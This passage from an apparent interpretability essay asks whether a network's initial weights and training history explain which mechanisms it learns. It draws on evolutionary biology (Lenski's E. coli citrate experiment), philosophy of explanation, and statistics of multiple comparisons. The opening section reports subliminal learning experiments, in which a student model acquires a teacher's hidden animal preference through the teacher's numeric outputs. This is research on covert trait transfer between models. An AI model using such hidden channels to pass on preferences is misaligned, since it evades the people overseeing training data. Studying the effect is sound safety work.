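*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that a shared initialization is necessary, because the student must share the structures that turn a preference into a particular shift in the numbers. Tang and colleagues' later experiments, which separated the initial weights from the rest of pretraining in Pythia and another family of language models, OLMo, contradict this. The table gives the share of students that became more likely than every control student to name the chosen animal, with their median gain in brackets.

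| What teacher and student shared | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% (35.3 points) | 86% (9.6 points) |
| Initial weights only | 47% (6.0 points) | 37% (2.1 points) |
| Data order (Pythia) or body of text (OLMo) only | 16% (1.9 points) | 48% (3.4 points) |
| Neither | 19% (0.8 points) | 37% (2.5 points) |

In Pythia, transfer was more common when the models shared their initial weights, so those weights apparently still had some effect after a full pretraining run on differently ordered data. In OLMo, sharing initial weights gave no advantage. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its numbers, even teachers and students from the same model had no consistent advantage.

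The effect is also sensitive to the training method. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the prompt and adapter size, and vanished when they trained all the weights. However, Tang and colleagues did get the effect when training all the weights of a small Pythia model. A successful transfer is therefore weak evidence that two models started from the same weights, and it doesn't show how either model's mechanisms arose.

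### When the start adds nothing

Even a complete record of the start may not improve an explanation of the result. In *Equilibrium Explanation* (1983), the philosopher Elliott Sober discusses R. A. Fisher's account of why many species have about equal numbers of males and females. When males are rarer, parents who produce more sons have more grandchildren on average, and the same goes for daughters when females are rarer. Selection therefore pushes the ratio towards one half from almost any starting point. Knowing the ratio in every past generation would not help a biologist explain the result any better, since other histories would have led to the same ratio.

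Some neural network results fit this pattern. In sparse parity, for example, the task determines which bits a successful network must find, whatever its initial weights.

Stephen Yablo's *Mental Causation* (1992) adds a standard for how detailed a cause should be, which he calls proportionality. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. It would have pecked at a crimson one too, so the triangle being red explains the peck better than the triangle being scarlet. By this standard, a list of a million initial weights is much too detailed to explain why a network learned one grammar rule and not another.

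Both arguments are compatible with tracing a mechanism back to its start. An equilibrium explanation works when nearly every start leads to the same result, so it can't explain why 60 runs end with mechanism X and 40 with Y. Proportionality rules out the full list of weights as an explanation but allows a coarser feature of them. In Ding and colleagues' networks, for instance, a frequency's initial strength influences whether that frequency survives, and the two are about equally detailed.

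Sceptics can answer that many outcomes may have no such feature. If the mechanism depends on how a million weights happen to combine with thousands of batches, no short description of the start would predict it, and a complete description would fail Yablo's test. This disagreement is partly empirical, because researchers can look for a short description and test it.

### When history is part of the answer

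The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that evolution would take a very different course if we could replay it from some point in the past. John Beatty's *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006) separates two claims in that argument. The first is that the same starting point can lead to different results. The second is that the result depends on what happened earlier. For a network, restarting one checkpoint with several data orders tests the first claim, and comparing restarts from different checkpoints tests the second.

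Naomi Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) compares researchers who study only finished models to creationists, who explain an organism's features without considering its evolutionary history. A structure in a trained network may be left over from an earlier stage of training, so its current use may not explain why it formed. In Singh and colleagues' two-layer transformer, for example, the final strategy relied on heads that in-context learning had used earlier, which a study of the finished network alone would have missed.

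The main reply is that different histories often converge. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues that evolution is predictable. For example, he notes that the rotating motor that drives many microbes' tails evolved separately in bacteria and archaea. If networks converge in the same way, the task and the training recipe explain the result, and the networks' histories are different routes to it.

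History may still matter when a result repeats. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, points out that populations may repeat a result because earlier history has already ruled out the alternatives. Networks trained by one recipe likewise share an architecture and a dataset. If they learn the same mechanism from different seeds, the initial weights made little difference within that recipe, but another recipe might produce a different mechanism.

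### Replaying evolution from frozen samples

An experiment with bacteria shows how to test whether a particular outcome depended on history. In 1988, Richard Lenski's laboratory founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestral clone. Each day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample that they can revive later, much as one can resume training from a checkpoint.

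Much of the evolution was repeatable. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, a typical population became about 70% fitter over 50,000 generations, while two typical populations differed in fitness by only a few per cent. All twelve populations lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose. An equilibrium explanation fits these results well, at least for populations with this ancestor.

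The medium contains plenty of citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't take it in when oxygen is present. One population evolved a weak ability to do so shortly before generation 31,500, and stronger versions later spread. The immediate cause was a duplicated stretch of DNA, which placed a silent gene for a citrate transporter next to a switch that is active when oxygen is present.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, investigated why this happened only once and so late. If it took an extremely rare mutation that could have occurred at any time, bacteria from samples of every age should have the same small chance of evolving the ability again. If earlier mutations had made it more likely, bacteria from later samples should evolve it more often.

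The researchers revived clones, each descended from a single cell, from different points in the population's history. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones sampled in the first 15,000 generations. Later clones evolved the ability to use citrate significantly more often. Blount concludes that at least one earlier mutation had made this ability more likely to evolve.

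The zeros alone would not have ruled out a constant small chance of the mutation, but the higher rate in later clones counts against it. At roughly 500 million new cells a day each, the twelve populations had together produced about 28 trillion cells by generation 31,500. If the mutation occurred at a constant rate of once in 28 trillion cells, a test of 17.4 trillion would find none about 54% of the time.

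These results don't give a date at which citrate use became likely. Even in later clones, the rate remained very low, so the outcome went from practically impossible to rare. The rise probably also happened in stages. By generation 20,000, at least three lineages coexisted, and all three included bacteria that could evolve citrate use, though some did so more readily than others. Blount takes this as a sign that several mutations contributed. Because the lineages differed, a clone from one of them can't represent the whole population at its date.

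The counts also don't show what the earlier mutations did. Blount interpreted them as making the final mutation more frequent. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, argue that weak citrate use could apparently have arisen at any time, and that its success depended on the rest of the genome and on competition from other bacteria. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* describes evidence that access to citrate was harmful until the bacteria had adapted to feeding on acetate, a waste product of their neighbours. The date when citrate use became likely would therefore depend on whether "likely" refers to the mutation or to its spread.

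Results from restarted networks would be similarly hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher restarts a network 30 times from each of two checkpoints, and mechanism X appears in none of the runs from step 500 and in four from step 1,000. The researcher would need more restarts before concluding anything about when X became more likely, because a split this uneven would occur about 11% of the time even if the true chance of X were the same at both checkpoints.

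### Searching through millions of weights

Even if the initial network contains a useful feature, researchers may struggle to find it. Looking only at the parts of a network that succeeded can mislead them. Suppose 8 of 256 neurons end up carrying a calculation, and 7 of those 8 were among the 100 neurons that started with large weights. Large weights raised a neuron's chances, but anyone who used them to predict which neurons would succeed would be wrong about 93 of those 100. Winning tickets have a related weakness, since researchers find their masks only after training.

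The number of possible features is another danger. Suppose a researcher trains 20 networks with a million weights each, and ten learn mechanism X and ten learn Y. The researcher then checks the sign of every initial weight in every run. An irrelevant weight could still happen to be positive in all the X runs and negative in all the Y runs, or the reverse. The probability of that is

2 × (1/2)²⁰ = 1/524,288

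With 20 seeds and a million weights, an average of about two weights would separate the runs perfectly by chance, and the probability of finding at least one is 85%. A rule based on such a weight would be right for all 20 seeds but no better than a coin toss on new ones.

Correlations have the same problem. For searches of different sizes, the table shows the correlation strength, positive or negative, that on average one irrelevant feature would exceed. The values apply if the features are independent and follow a bell curve.

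| Number of seeds | Search of 1,000 features | Search of 1 million features |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 278 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The last row uses the number of runs in Yang and Park's city experiment, whose transformer probably has about a million weights. A search through its individual initial weights should find a correlation of about 0.29 even if none of them mattered. Their probe's correlation of 0.32 would be much weaker evidence if it had come from such a search.

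Individual weights are also poor candidates for predictors because a neuron's position in its layer is arbitrary. A sensible feature has the same value however the neurons are ordered. Examples are the total strength of a frequency and the number of favourable neurons. Researchers still need to choose the feature before they look at the outcomes, or test it on new runs.

Choosing a feature in advance also greatly reduces the number of training runs an experiment needs. If a feature's true correlation with the outcome is 0.4 and it is the only feature tested, about 25 runs give an even chance of detecting the correlation at the usual 5% level. If it is one of a million features tested, and the researcher corrects strictly for the size of the search, the same chance requires about 170 runs.
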